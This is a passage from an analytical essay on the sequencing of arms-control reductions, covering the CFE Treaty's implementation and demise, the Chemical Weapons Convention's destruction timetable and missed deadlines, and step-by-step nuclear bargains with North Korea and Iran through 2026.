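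The memorandum that Woolsey's speech accompanies shows how much this changed the meaning of parity. The Congressional Budget Office scored ground forces in central Europe by quality as well as number. By that measure, the Pact led NATO by about 1.5 to 1 in 1988. After Gorbachev's unilateral cuts and the loss of his allies, the Soviet Union alone was roughly level with NATO. The treaty would then put NATO ahead by 1.7 to 1. The Soviet Union could not make up the loss by taking over its former allies' shares, because the treaty barred any state from holding more than a third of the total.

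Equal ceilings for the two groups of states thus came to give one of them a large advantage. The no-advantage principle in the 1961 Joint Statement covered any "group of States", but it depended on the groups lasting as long as the schedule.

The treaty survived the Soviet breakup because it had made individual states responsible for the cuts. Eight successor states inherited the Soviet obligations, and in May 1992 they met in Tashkent to divide the equipment and the limits. The 40-month reduction period began on 17 July 1992. When the new governments declared that December how many tanks they each held above their limits, the total was 1,789 short of the original Soviet obligation.

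Much of the shortfall came from the wars in the Caucasus and Moldova. Irregular forces had taken some of the tanks, and departing Russian troops had left others behind as scrap. Armenia and Azerbaijan, which were at war with each other, declared no excess, though they reported equipment above their limits. They wanted credit for weapons destroyed in battle, which the treaty did not allow. By November 1994 the shortfall in tanks was down to 539, but the shortfall in armored vehicles had grown from 819 to 1,394.

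### What the states destroyed

A state could reduce a tank by cutting it up, blowing it up or smashing it, as FAS's *Reductions* describes. It could also convert the tank for civilian work, put it on display or use it as a target. The host state had no right to refuse inspectors who wanted to watch.

By the end of the second phase the states were ahead of schedule, having made more than 70 percent of the reductions when 60 percent were due. By the final deadline in November 1995 they had removed 47,424 pieces of equipment, including 18,295 tanks. This was 95 percent of the requirement, according to Wallner (1997), in *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements*.

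Money caused several of the delays. Belarus stopped work in February 1995 because it would rather sell its tanks than pay to destroy them, and it resumed in October after Germany promised help. Germany spent over 100 million marks on its own reductions, even though it sold or gave much of its excess to NATO allies. Other countries labelled weapons as awaiting export, which took them out of the count. In these cases, weapons moved from one army to another instead of being destroyed.

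Russia met its obligations west of the Urals, excluding the Black Sea Fleet. It did worse on its political pledge to destroy 14,500 pieces of equipment in the east. By the end of 1995 it had destroyed only about a third of them, and it complained about the cost. The other states gave it until 2000 and agreed that, under certain conditions, leaving vehicles outdoors with their hoods open until they decayed would count as destruction. The poorer record in the east would be expected from a promise with no legal force and no inspectors, though Russia also lacked money.

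By May 1996 the total had passed 58,000, and later estimates run to more than 70,000, depending on the period they cover. The schedule accounts for only part of these reductions. In November 1995 the United States had 1,254 tanks in Europe, less than a third of its limit, because it had sent many units to the Gulf War and was shrinking its army anyway. Russia was short of money. FAS warns against reading the figures as the treaty's own achievement. The schedule probably helped most clearly by making the withdrawals visible and hard to reverse, since states had to destroy or convert much of the equipment they no longer wanted while other states watched.

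### Parity without blocs

The limits on the flanks caused the first serious breach. They followed the boundaries of Soviet military districts, and after 1991 they restricted where Russia could put weapons inside its own borders. Russia could keep only 580 armored vehicles in active units in the flank region while it was fighting a war in Chechnya. It was over the flank limits when they took effect in November 1995. The other parties called this a technical violation, and in May 1996 they moved the boundaries of the zone and gave Russia three years to comply.

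The treaty's division into two groups was harder to fix. Poland, Hungary and the other former Soviet allies still belonged to the Eastern group under the treaty, but by 2004 all of them had joined NATO. Adding their tank limits to NATO's gives 1990 ceilings of 26,850 for NATO's members and 13,150 for the former Soviet republics in the treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had left the treaty framework when they became independent, so they joined NATO with no limits. The treaty was written to guarantee equality, but it now allowed one side about twice as many tanks as the other, although actual holdings were much lower than the ceilings.

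In November 1999 the parties signed an adapted treaty, which replaced the limits on the two groups with limits for each country and each territory. At the same summit Russia promised to withdraw its forces from Georgia and Moldova. NATO's members then refused to ratify the new treaty until Russia had withdrawn them. Russia ratified it and called the link between ratification and withdrawal "illegitimate", according to NTI, an American research organization. The parties never resolved this new dispute over sequencing.

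Russia stopped implementing the original treaty in December 2007, after asking unsuccessfully for a cut in NATO's total to offset its enlargement. NATO's members stopped applying the treaty to Russia in 2011 but continued to exchange data and conduct inspections with the remaining parties. In 2023, one observer told Arms Control Today (*Russia Formally Withdraws From CFE Treaty*) that the treaty's remaining value lay in these exchanges and inspections rather than in its numerical limits.

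Russia gave notice of withdrawal on 9 June 2023, sixteen months after it invaded Ukraine, and left on 7 November. According to Graef's *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, it cited NATO's enlargement, including Finland's accession that spring, and the failure to ratify the adapted treaty. NATO announced the day Russia left that its members would suspend the treaty. In a note reproduced in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, Germany explained that without Russia its duties had become "to a large extent unilateral obligations". Just Security's *The CFE Treaty’s Demise and the OSCE* argues that NATO finally decided to suspend because Belarus, Russia's ally, was still a party. Belarus also suspended the treaty in June 2024.

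Graef blames the treaty's failure on the lack of any agreement about Russia's place in Europe, but still calls the treaty a great success. Both judgments seem right. The reduction schedule achieved its purpose within about three years, but the ceilings were meant to be permanent and were based on a division of Europe that had ended before the first deadline.

### Proposals for Ukraine

Some analysts want to reuse the treaty's methods. Simonet (2025), in *The CFE Treaty Is Dead*, proposes a "mini-CFE" to support a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine. It would restrict heavy weapons in designated areas, with data exchanges and inspections. His precedent is Bosnia, where the former enemies agreed in June 1996 to limit the same five categories of weapons on a 16-month, two-phase schedule. They destroyed 6,580 heavy weapons. Graef (2025) suggests that the Organization for Security and Co-operation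 in Europe, which oversees several European military agreements, could help monitor a ceasefire.

Both writers recognize that the old categories are out of date, because drones have done so much of the fighting. Drones would be harder to count than tanks because they are small and cheap, and factories can replace them quickly. Geography would also be a problem. A zone of equal depth on each side of the front would cover a much larger share of Ukraine than of Russia, and Russia could keep equipment just outside it, as the Soviet Union did beyond the Urals. Ukraine would probably need limits on Russian forces well behind the line, or outside guarantees, before it could treat equal numbers inside the zone as equal security.

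## The Chemical Weapons Convention: the order of destruction

Destroying poison gas safely takes a special plant, whereas a crew can cut up a tank in a day. Negotiators in the 1980s expected it to take ten years to destroy the world's stocks, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which states began signing in January 1993, set a timetable for those years. Its stated principle was levelling out, which the INF and CFE treaties had applied to the two sides' forces without using the term.

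The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of poison gas in war, but states could still make and store it. Many joined on condition that they could retaliate in kind if attacked with gas, and this was the usual reason for keeping a stock.

### Fears about the ten years

Diplomats at the Conference on Disarmament, a forum of 40 states in Geneva, agreed that no state should gain a military advantage while chemical weapons were being destroyed. Bernauer (1990), in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains why they found this hard to arrange. If every state destroyed the same tonnage each year, one with a small stockpile would soon have nothing left, while the United States and the Soviet Union would have usable arsenals until late in the decade. States that refused to join could keep all their weapons. France also expected difficulties that might prolong the timetable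 or call it into question, which would be worst for states that had disarmed early.

In 1985 France proposed destroying chemical weapons in three stages, with a condition to be met before each new stage could begin. The main holders would reach parity by the end of the fifth year, and states could keep a militarily significant stock until the eighth. In 1987 France went further and proposed "security stocks". Any party could keep or build up 1,000 to 2,000 tons of chemical agent, made at a single plant open to inspectors but stored at undisclosed places. Parties would destroy these stocks in the last two years of the schedule.

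Security stocks would have protected small holders but would also have let a state with no chemical weapons acquire some under a treaty meant to abolish them. Most delegations objected that the weapons would spread and that verification would become harder. Some observers suspected that France had a small stock or was planning one. President Mitterrand withdrew the proposal in September 1988 and told the UN General Assembly that France had no chemical weapons.

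West Germany and Italy wanted to protect states with small stockpiles without new production. Under their plan, the states with the largest stockpiles would cut them to an agreed tonnage in five years, and all possessors would then destroy the rest in equal yearly steps. The United States and the Soviet Union did not support this plan and preferred to reach equal levels in the eighth year.

Setting equal levels also required a common unit, because a ton of nerve agent is far deadlier than a ton of mustard gas. China proposed multiplying the weight of each agent by its toxicity, and Belgium proposed converting lethal agents into an equivalent weight of mustard gas. Mongolia thought these formulas were too complicated and wanted to compare weights within broad categories.

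### The American reserve and the 1990 agreement

The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Challenges Soviets to Cut Chemical Arms by 80%* describes a different safeguard, which President Bush offered the UN in September 1989. The United States would destroy more than 80 percent of its stock while the talks continued if the Soviet Union cut its own to the same level. It would destroy 98 percent within eight years of a global treaty if the Soviet Union joined, and the last 2 percent once every state capable of making chemical weapons had joined.

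The United States gave up less with this offer than it seemed to. Congress had already ordered that the country's older weapons, some 80 to 90 percent of the stock, be destroyed by 1997. Meanwhile the Pentagon was producing *binary* weapons, which hold two less toxic chemicals that mix on the way to the target. Bernauer reports that the administration even considered asking to continue production after the treaty took effect.

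The Soviet Union objected to the condition on the last 2 percent, and it wanted American production to stop. According to a former American negotiator quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Accord Reducing Chemical Arms to Be Signed Today* (1990), each government gave the other what it wanted. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed an agreement on 1 June 1990, and a White House (1990) fact sheet lists its terms:

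- Both sides would stop production when the agreement took effect and start destroying their stocks by the end of 1992.
- Each would destroy at least half of its declared stock by the end of 1999 and have no more than 5,000 tons by the end of 2002.
- Under a global convention, each would come down to 500 tons by the eighth year. The two governments would propose a special conference to decide whether enough states had joined for everyone to destroy the rest.

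This was levelling out, in which both sides reduce to the same ceiling. The United States had an estimated 25,000 to 30,000 tons, and the Soviet Union had reportedly told American officials that it had about 40,000. On those figures, the Soviet Union would have had to destroy about 35,000 tons and the United States 20,000 to 25,000 to reach the first ceiling of 5,000 tons.

The Pentagon, however, put the Soviet stock at 75,000 tons. If that was right, the Soviet figure of 40,000 tons left out 35,000 tons, seven times the 5,000-ton ceiling. Inspectors would check only the destruction, the weakness Stevenson had pointed out in 1961.

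The final reserve of 500 tons had little military use, since a French study put the smallest militarily significant stock at 1,000 tons. The reserve's main purpose was to press other states to join. India's delegate told the Conference in August 1990 that it would discourage them, because states would avoid "a convention whose future is uncertain" (Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin, 1990).

The United States gave up the reserve after the Gulf War. Although Iraq had chemical weapons, the crisis did not lead the United States to reaffirm its policy of retaliating in kind, according to remarks by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson in the Meselson Archive's *Confidential Conference Notes* (1991). That May, Bush's *Statement on Chemical Weapons* (1991) committed the country unconditionally to destroying its whole stock within ten years of the convention's entry into force, and renounced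 any use of the weapons from that date, even in retaliation. The Heritage Foundation's *Four Principles for Curtailing The Proliferation of Biological and Chemical Arms* objected that this would leave the country exposed to chemical attack.

The 1990 agreement never entered into force, so the ceiling of 5,000 tons never bound either government.

### The timetable in the Verification Annex

The convention entered into force on 29 April 1997. Its Verification Annex sets the order of destruction in Part IV(A), paragraphs 15 to 28, as published by the OPCW, the organization that carries out the inspections.

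Paragraph 15 lists four aims: keeping every state's security undiminished throughout the destruction period, building confidence in the early years, gradually gaining experience in destroying the weapons, and having rules that work for any mix of weapons and any method of destruction. It bases the order of destruction on "the principle of levelling out". The next two paragraphs divide the weapons into categories and set the deadlines in years from entry into force.

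| Category | Contents | Comparison factor | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons based on the most dangerous listed chemicals, such as nerve agents and mustard gas | None stated; in practice, weight of agent | Start by year 2; destroy 1% by year 3, 20% by year 5, 45% by year 7, all by year 10 |
| 2 | Weapons based on all other chemicals | Weight of the chemicals | Start by year 1; equal yearly amounts; all by year 5 |
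| 3 | Unfilled munitions and devices, and equipment designed for use with chemical weapons | Fill volume for munitions and devices; number of items for equipment | Start by year 1; equal yearly amounts; all by year 5 |

During the negotiations, China, France and others suggested destroying the most dangerous weapons first. The final order was nearly the reverse because Categories 2 and 3 were technically easier to destroy, according to the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis*. States also had to finish testing their first plant for Category 1 weapons by year 2.

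The percentages applied to Category 1 as a whole, so a state whose stock was half mustard gas and half nerve agent could reach 45 percent in year 7 without destroying any nerve agent. The rules for binary weapons were stricter. A state had to destroy the two components in the proportions that the weapon used, and had to destroy any surplus of the less important component within two years of starting destruction. Otherwise it could have counted the destruction of a cheap ingredient as progress while keeping the more important one.

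A state that expected to miss its destruction targets for years 3, 5 or 7 could propose lower ones within 120 days of entry into force, if the cause was exceptional and beyond its control. After that, it could request an extension at least 180 days before a target fell due. An extension did not lower later targets, so a state given more time to destroy the 1 percent due in year 3 still had to reach the full 20 percent in year 5.

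The rules for extending the final deadline were tougher. A state had to apply by the end of year 9 with a detailed plan, and the Conference of all the parties would decide, acting on a recommendation from a smaller Executive Council. During the extension the state had to report every 90 days and normally paid for the inspections. No extension could run beyond 29 April 2012, 15 years after entry into force. The treaty's paragraphs on extensions contain no procedure for a state that also missed that date.

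### What remained of levelling out

The text refers to levelling out, but its percentages are the same for every state, so the cuts are proportional. Suppose State A has 40,000 tons of Category 1 weapons and State B has 1,600. The table shows the most that each could still have under three schedules: the convention's, the 1989 draft's requirement that each state destroy at least a ninth of its stock in each of nine yearly periods, and the West German–Italian plan's, with an agreed level of 1,600 tons.

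| Tons remaining, A / B | Year 5 | Year 7 | Year 9 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West German–Italian plan | 1,600 / 1,600 | 960 / 960 | 320 / 320 | 0 / 0 |
| One-ninth a year (1989 draft) | 22,222 / 889 | 13,333 / 533 | 4,444 / 178 | 0 / 0 |
| Convention | 32,000 / 1,280 | 22,000 / 880 | 22,000 / 880 | 0 / 0 |

Under the convention, A has 25 times as much as B until the last day. In year 7, B falls below the 1,000 tons that the French study considered militarily significant, while A may keep 22,000 tons for another three years, which is the situation France had wanted to prevent.

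The American analysis of the convention explains the wording by redefining "levelling out" to mean that states with larger stocks destroy more each year, so that all of them finish together. Any proportional schedule that ends at zero has the same result.

By 1989, "levelling out" had already taken on a looser meaning. Supporters of the one-ninth rule said it would level out stocks at a late stage, and in Bernauer's summary, Mongolia expected it to leave "approximately equal quantities" after eight or nine years. In the example above, the rule would leave A with 4,444 tons and B with 178. The difference would fall from 38,400 tons to 4,266, but A would still have about 25 times as much as B. France and a few others complained at the time that levelling out would come too late.

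The final percentages moved further from levelling out, because they let a state leave 55 percent of its stock for the last three years. This was probably because the Soviet Union had no working destruction plant, the American programme was already late, and neither government could have promised to destroy a ninth of its stock in the second year.

Negotiators may also have expected the 1990 agreement to level out the stocks. It required the two largest holders to destroy half of their stocks by the end of 1999, while the convention, because of when it entered into force, required only 1 percent by April 2000. Without the agreement, the only legal provision for levelling out was the sentence in paragraph 15.

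### Missed deadlines

Russia declared about 40,000 tons and the United States about 27,800. Both fell behind.

| Share of Category 1 destroyed | Original deadline | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | April 2000 | 1997 | 2003 |
| 20% | April 2002 | 2001 | 2007 |
| 45% | April 2004 | 2007 | 2009 |
| 100% | April 2007 | July 2023 | September 2017 |

The other parties granted extensions for the missed intermediate targets, and in December 2006 they moved the final deadline for the United States and Russia to April 2012, the latest date the convention allowed. Both countries missed it. That spring, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton said the United States had destroyed 89 percent of its stockpile, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Russia had destroyed about 62 percent.

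The parties had expected some states to miss the deadline. In December 2011 they voted 101 to 1, with Iran against, that late states should finish as soon as possible, set their own target dates and report regularly. The decision neither extended the deadline nor penalized states for missing it.

The American delay began well before the convention. In March 1988 the Pentagon told Congress that it would need until 1997 instead of 1994 to destroy the stockpile, at a cost of $2.7 billion. The work lasted until 2023 and cost roughly $40 billion.

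The army had decided to destroy the weapons where they were stored instead of taking them to a central incinerator, so it had to build plants at eight sites on the mainland and one on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific. By August 1990 the Johnston Atoll plant was 32 months late and at least $190 million over its budget of $371 million. Many people living near the mainland sites opposed burning nerve agent there. Congress had the army look for other methods, and the plants in Colorado and Kentucky that used them were the last to finish.

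Local protests also closed the only Soviet destruction plant, on the Volga, before it could start work. Russia then ran short of money. Estimates of its programme's cost ranged from three to eight billion dollars, but the federal government delivered only 14 percent of the funds it had promised for 1995 to 1997. Russia's first plant opened in December 2002, and the United States, Germany and other countries paid for part of the construction.

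The smaller possessors were much quicker. Albania finished in 2007, South Korea in 2008 and India in March 2009, when Russia still had more than half of its original stock. France had predicted this in the 1980s, but the states that disarmed first did not treat it as an emergency.

### Why the delay did not end the bargain

In April 2012 Russia still had about 15,000 tons left to destroy and the United States about 2,800. The gap of some 12,000 tons was about the same as in 1997, but Russia's stock had gone from 1.4 times the size of the American stock to more than 5 times. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in September 2017, which gave the United States the advantage, since it still had chemical weapons for almost six more years. On the day Russia finished, Vladimir Putin complained that the Americans kept postponing their deadline. Neither country left the convention or stopped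 destroying its weapons in response to the other's delay.

The usual explanation is that the weapons had little military value. Congress considered the old American stock obsolete and dangerous. To cover a mile of front, an army needs about a ton of agent, special equipment and trained troops. The United States and Russia also had nuclear weapons, and by 1991 the US government had decided it could deter chemical attacks without chemical weapons of its own.

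But opinions about the military value of chemical weapons had changed quickly. In the late 1980s the Pentagon was still buying binary shells and France was considering building an arsenal, and Iraq had used gas extensively against Iranian troops. Low military value explains the large powers' patience after the Cold War better than it explains the attitude of every state that had the weapons.

It also mattered that the delays were in destruction, because other controls already applied. States had to stop production at once and declare their stocks within 30 days. Inspectors checked the declared weapons, could seal the stores and install monitoring equipment, and watched the destruction. Paragraph 10 barred states from replacing old agent or modifying munitions. A Russian shell awaiting destruction in 2012 was therefore in a monitored store and getting older. To use it, Russia would have had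 to remove it in view of the inspectors, which would have warned other states of a breakout.

The causes of the delay were easy to see. American officials, for example, were paying for a Russian destruction plant and knew how far along it was. For most of the period the United States and Russia were both late, so neither was well placed to accuse the other.

The convention also didn't make one state's destruction depend on another's progress, which probably helped. Under the French plan of 1985, Russia's failure to destroy its first 1 percent on time could have halted destruction everywhere for three years.

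All these conditions applied at once, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Low military value seems the most important, because governments would hardly have tolerated a five-to-one lead in weapons they thought could decide a war, however close the inspections.

### Undeclared stocks

Every percentage in the timetable was a share of what a state had declared. After the fall of Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, Libya's new government found shells filled with mustard gas that he had left out of his declaration. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tons of chemicals. International investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin again in 2017.

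In March 2018, less than six months after Russia announced that it had finished destroying its declared chemical weapons, a former Russian spy and his daughter were poisoned in the English city of Salisbury with Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied involvement. Such an attack takes far too little agent to affect a balance measured in thousands of tons. Any party to the convention can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspect site in another party's territory, but no government did so in the convention's first 25 years.

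## Iran and North Korea: exchanging unlike concessions step by step

The Chemical Weapons Convention required the same thing of every state that had poison gas. The United States and other powers made a different kind of bargain with North Korea and Iran, in which one side restrained its nuclear program and the other supplied fuel, released money or lifted sanctions. In 1963 American officials could not agree on how many soldiers a missile was worth, but an exchange of unlike things does not need a common rate, because each side only has to value what it gets more than what it gives. The parties to these bargains still had to agree on whose step was due next, and they repeatedly failed to.

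### North Korea: action for action

In 1994 North Korea froze its plutonium plants at Yongbyon in exchange for a promise of two power reactors and 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year. The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. The two Koreas, the United States, China, Japan and Russia began new talks in 2003.

In September 2005 the six governments agreed on a joint statement in which North Korea promised to abandon its nuclear weapons and programs. They agreed to proceed in phases under the principle of "commitment for commitment, action for action" (PA-X, a database of peace agreements, 2005). The principle ruled out a demand that one side do everything first, but it did not specify the order of the actions.

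The statement also said that the other five countries would discuss giving North Korea a power reactor "at an appropriate time". The American negotiator, Christopher Hill, accepted this, subject to several "understandings" that he read out in *Assistant Secretary of State Christopher R. Hill's Statement at the Closing Plenary* (2005). One was that the appropriate time would come only after North Korea had eliminated its weapons and inspectors had verified it. North Korea replied the next day that the reactor had to come first.

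That same month the US Treasury accused a bank in Macau of laundering North Korean money, and the bank froze about $25 million. North Korea boycotted the talks and tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

The agreement of 13 February 2007 gave North Korea 60 days to shut and seal Yongbyon and readmit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. The first 50,000 tons of fuel oil would start to arrive within the same 60 days, according to the text in "The World and Japan" Database (2007). Yongbyon was still running when the deadline passed in April, because North Korea was waiting for its $25 million and few banks would handle the money. After receiving the money in June, North Korea said it would carry out the agreement, the Arms Control Association reported. By mid-July it had shut the plants and readmitted inspectors, and it received the 50,000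 tons of oil in return, according to the Arms Control Association's *NK Shuts Down Reactor; Talks Progress*.

In October 2007 the six governments agreed on a second phase. By the end of the year North Korea would declare all its nuclear programs and disable the reactor, the reprocessing plant (which extracts plutonium from used fuel) and the fuel factory, as NTI's *Second Phase Actions for the Implementation of the Joint Statement* sets out. Disabling meant removing or damaging enough equipment that a restart would take about a year. The other governments would bring the total fuel aid to a million tons.

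Under the agreement, the United States would also start removing North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism "in parallel with" North Korea's actions. But the *U.S. State Department Statement on the Second Phase Actions* said that American action on the list "will depend on" the declaration and the disabling. North Korea could read the agreement as requiring simultaneous steps, while the United States treated its own step as a reward that would follow North Korea's actions.

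### The collapse over verification

North Korea missed the deadline for the declaration and slowed the disabling work, complaining that the fuel was late. In May 2008 it handed over about 18,000 pages of operating records, and on 26 June it delivered the declaration. President Bush lifted some trade restrictions the same day and told Congress he intended to remove North Korea from the terrorism list after 45 days. The next day North Korea blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of television cameras.

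The 45 days ended in August, and the United States left North Korea on the list. It first wanted a written plan for checking the declaration, including visits to undeclared sites and samples of soil and waste, from which laboratories could estimate how much plutonium North Korea had made. North Korea answered that it had delivered its declaration, that the October agreement had promised the delisting in return, and that verification belonged to a later phase. North Korea had a fair case on the wording, but the Americans also had a point, because the agreement called for a "complete and correct" declaration and nobody could tell without checking whether it was correct.

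North Korea stopped disabling its plants and had the inspectors' seals removed from the reprocessing plant. In October Hill returned from Pyongyang with an understanding on verification, part of it only oral, and the United States took North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. North Korea then denied that it had agreed to let inspectors take samples. The talks ended in December without a written plan, and the United States said the fuel shipments would stop.

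| | North Korea was waiting for | The United States was waiting for |
|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | A power reactor | Verified elimination of weapons and programs |
| April 2007 | The $25 million from Macau | The shutdown of Yongbyon |
| August 2008 | Removal from the terrorism list | A written plan for verification |
| December 2008 | The rest of the fuel | Written consent to samples |

By early 2009 North Korea had received about three-quarters of the promised fuel. In April, after the UN Security Council condemned a rocket launch, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in May it tested a second nuclear device. Inspectors have not returned, and the IAEA now relies on satellite images, which show a newly finished extension to an enrichment plant at Yongbyon, according to AFP's *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). *South Korea ditches 'denuclearization-first'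 strategy* (Gong, 2026) reports that South Korea has recently stopped insisting on denuclearization as the first step, but that experts doubt this will bring North Korea back to talks.

### Iran's interim deal of 2013

Iran's program relied on centrifuges, which enrich uranium by raising its share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. That share is 0.7 percent in natural uranium. Most power reactors need less than 5 percent, and weapons need about 90 percent. By 2013 Iran had a stock of uranium enriched to 20 percent, which takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach 90 percent.

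In November 2013 Iran made a six-month deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It agreed not to enrich uranium above 5 percent and to freeze progress at its main plants. It would dilute half of its stock of 20 percent enriched uranium to no more than 5 percent and turn the other half into oxide for reactor fuel. The Arms Control Association's *Text of the Joint Plan of Action* also includes the condition "No reconversion line", which barred Iran from building equipment to turn the oxide back into a gas that centrifuges could enrich.

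Dilution is simple but slow to reverse. Mixing one kilogram of uranium enriched to 20 percent with about 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium gives about 4.5 kilograms at 5 percent. To get the original kilogram back, Iran would have to run the mixture through its centrifuges again.

In return, Iran got, among other things, access to $4.2 billion of its own oil revenue, which sanctions had frozen in foreign banks. The six powers released it in eight instalments.

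| Date in 2014 | Instalment ($ million) | Total so far ($ million) | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | 550 | 550 | |
| 1 March | 450 | 1,000 | Half of the dilution finished |
| 7 March | 550 | 1,550 | |
| 10 April | 550 | 2,100 | |
| 15 April | 450 | 2,550 | All of the dilution finished |
| 14 May | 550 | 3,100 | |
| 17 June | 550 | 3,650 | |
| 20 July | 550 | 4,200 | Held back until the last day of the deal |

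Neither side risked much on any one date. If Iran had quit just after a payment, it would have gained at most $550 million, while the main sanctions on its oil and banks stayed in force and around $100 billion remained inaccessible. If the powers had stopped paying in April, Iran would have lost some months of enrichment work but none of its centrifuges. Both sides kept to the schedule and extended the deal while they negotiated a longer one.

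### The gate of January 2016

The negotiators finished the longer agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, on 14 July 2015, and split its start into two stages. On Adoption Day, 18 October, the United States and the European Union published the legal acts that would lift their sanctions, and Iran began cutting back its program. The sanctions would end only on Implementation Day, which had no fixed date and depended on the IAEA confirming that Iran had finished these cuts.

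One annex covered only this sequence. In the text published by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, European sanctions end "simultaneously with the IAEA-verified implementation by Iran". The UN Security Council (2015) asked the head of the IAEA to report as soon as inspectors had verified a listed set of Iranian actions, and that report would end the earlier UN sanctions. No government could vote on whether Iran had taken those actions, so the agreement avoided a repeat of the 1946 dispute over who would certify each stage.

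Iran therefore did the physical work first, but Western governments had already published their legal acts. Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,100, shipped some 11 tons of enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of its Arak reactor with concrete. The IAEA confirmed this on 16 January 2016, 90 days after Adoption Day, and the first sanctions ended in return (Iran Watch, *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*). The later stages mostly followed a calendar, with more sanctions relief due in October 2023 and the Security Council due to close Iran's nuclear file in October 2025.

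The remedies for cheating were unequal. Any party other than Iran could complain of serious non-performance, and UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Permanent members could veto that vote, so a single Western permanent member could bring the sanctions back. Iran's only remedy was to stop keeping its own promises, which it said in the agreement it would do if sanctions returned.

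### The withdrawal and what followed

President Trump withdrew the United States from the JCPOA on 8 May 2018, objecting that its limits would expire and did not cover missiles. He did so "[d]espite Iran's verified compliance with the deal", according to the Arms Control Association's *JCPOA at a glance*. The United States restored all its sanctions within 180 days, and Iran's oil exports fell by more than three-quarters.

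Iran kept to the limits for another year while European governments looked for ways to make up its losses. From May 2019 it broke the limits one at a time, and said it would reverse each breach if the sanctions relief returned. It resumed enrichment to 20 percent in January 2021 and reached 60 percent that April. President Biden wanted to restore the agreement, but Iran's supreme leader insisted that the United States lift its sanctions first, since it was the first to leave the agreement. Iran also wanted a guarantee that no later president would withdraw, which Biden had no power to give.

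Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025. In September Britain, France and Germany used the 30-day procedure to restore UN sanctions, three weeks before the right to do so would have expired. Russia and China refused to recognize the result.

After a second war began in February 2026, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June that set a new order of steps. Naharnet's *Full text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026) reproduces it as an American official read it to reporters. The United States would waive its oil sanctions at once and lift a naval blockade within 30 days. Iran would let ships through the Strait of Hormuz and leave its nuclear program unchanged. The two governments left the harder exchange, an end to all sanctions in return for a settlement on enriched uranium, to a final deal due within 60 days. They would negotiate that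 deal only once the first measures were under way.

The United States and Iran disagreed almost immediately about what Iran had to do in return for the oil waiver. On 22 June the Treasury issued a 60-day licence, and its secretary, Scott Bessent, said Iran had committed to admitting inspectors (DeCamp 2026, *US Treasury Department Issues Waiver for Iranian Oil Sales Amid Switzerland Talks*). The next day Iran's foreign ministry said no visit to the bombed sites was scheduled (Asharq Al-Awsat 2026, *Iran's Foreign Ministry Says No Visit Scheduled for UN Inspectors*). The memorandum mentions IAEA supervision only for diluting uranium under the final deal, so the text supports Iran's position on this point.

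About two weeks later the United States revoked the licence and struck Iran again, accusing it of attacking ships in the strait (Raufoglu, *US Strikes Iran, Revokes Oil License As Cease-Fire Wobbles*). Iran called the revocation a "clear violation" of the memorandum (IANS, *Iran accuses US of violating June MoU after sanctions relief reversal*, 2026).

In December the blockade was still in place (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Rubio*, 2026), and the Treasury was planning more sanctions (Shalal, *US Treasury says its moves to isolate Iran's economy are working*, 2026). Iran had told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while under military threat (AP, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026).

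### What each side could take back

The record supports part of a common objection to these bargains, which is that the weaker party gives up nuclear plants and secrets for good, while the stronger party can restore sanctions with a signature.

| Concession | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| American oil waiver for Iran, June 2026 | Revoked after about two weeks |
| American sanctions relief for Iran, January 2016 | Fully reversed within 180 days of the decision |
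| Shutdown of North Korea's reprocessing plant, 2007 | Reversed within months of the inspectors' expulsion in 2009 |
| Disabling of the Yongbyon reactor, 2007–08 | Reversed in 2013 |
| Dilution and conversion of Iran's 20 percent uranium, 2014 | Iran took about a year to rebuild a similar stock after 2021 |
| Concrete in the core of the Arak reactor, January 2016 | Never reversed |
| Fuel oil and released funds | Impossible to recover once used |
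| North Korea's operating records, 2008 | Impossible to take back |

The stronger parties could withdraw permission to trade faster than any other concession. This made the permission less valuable, because a bank or an oil company will not make a ten-year investment based on a 60-day licence. Many large European banks stayed out of Iran even after January 2016 because they feared that American sanctions would return. But the stronger parties also gave fuel and cash, which they could not recover, and they limited the risk by handing these over in small amounts.

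The nuclear concessions were easier to reverse than the objection suggests. North Korea had only disabled its reprocessing plant, so it had the plant working again within months. Iran gave up centrifuges and uranium but kept the engineers who knew how to replace them. After 2019 it also gained experience with faster centrifuges, and no later agreement could remove that experience.

Information is the clearest example of a concession that can't be taken back. American analysts reportedly found traces of enriched uranium on the North Korean records, which were supposed to document only the plutonium program. Khrushchev feared in 1961 that inspectors would learn too much before disarmament began, and a state that expects air strikes has more reason to fear this. Iran now accuses the IAEA of helping its attackers, although Western governments knew about the plants at Natanz and Fordow before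 inspectors first visited them.

### Did the steps only buy time?

Critics of stepwise deals argue that the weaker party collects the benefits, keeps working in secret and leaves when it is ready. North Korea is their best example. In November 2010 it showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a centrifuge hall at Yongbyon, in part of the fuel factory it had agreed to disable. It said the hall held 2,000 centrifuges. Hecker thought North Korea could not have built them from scratch in the 19 months since the inspectors left. Much of the work therefore probably took place during the talks.

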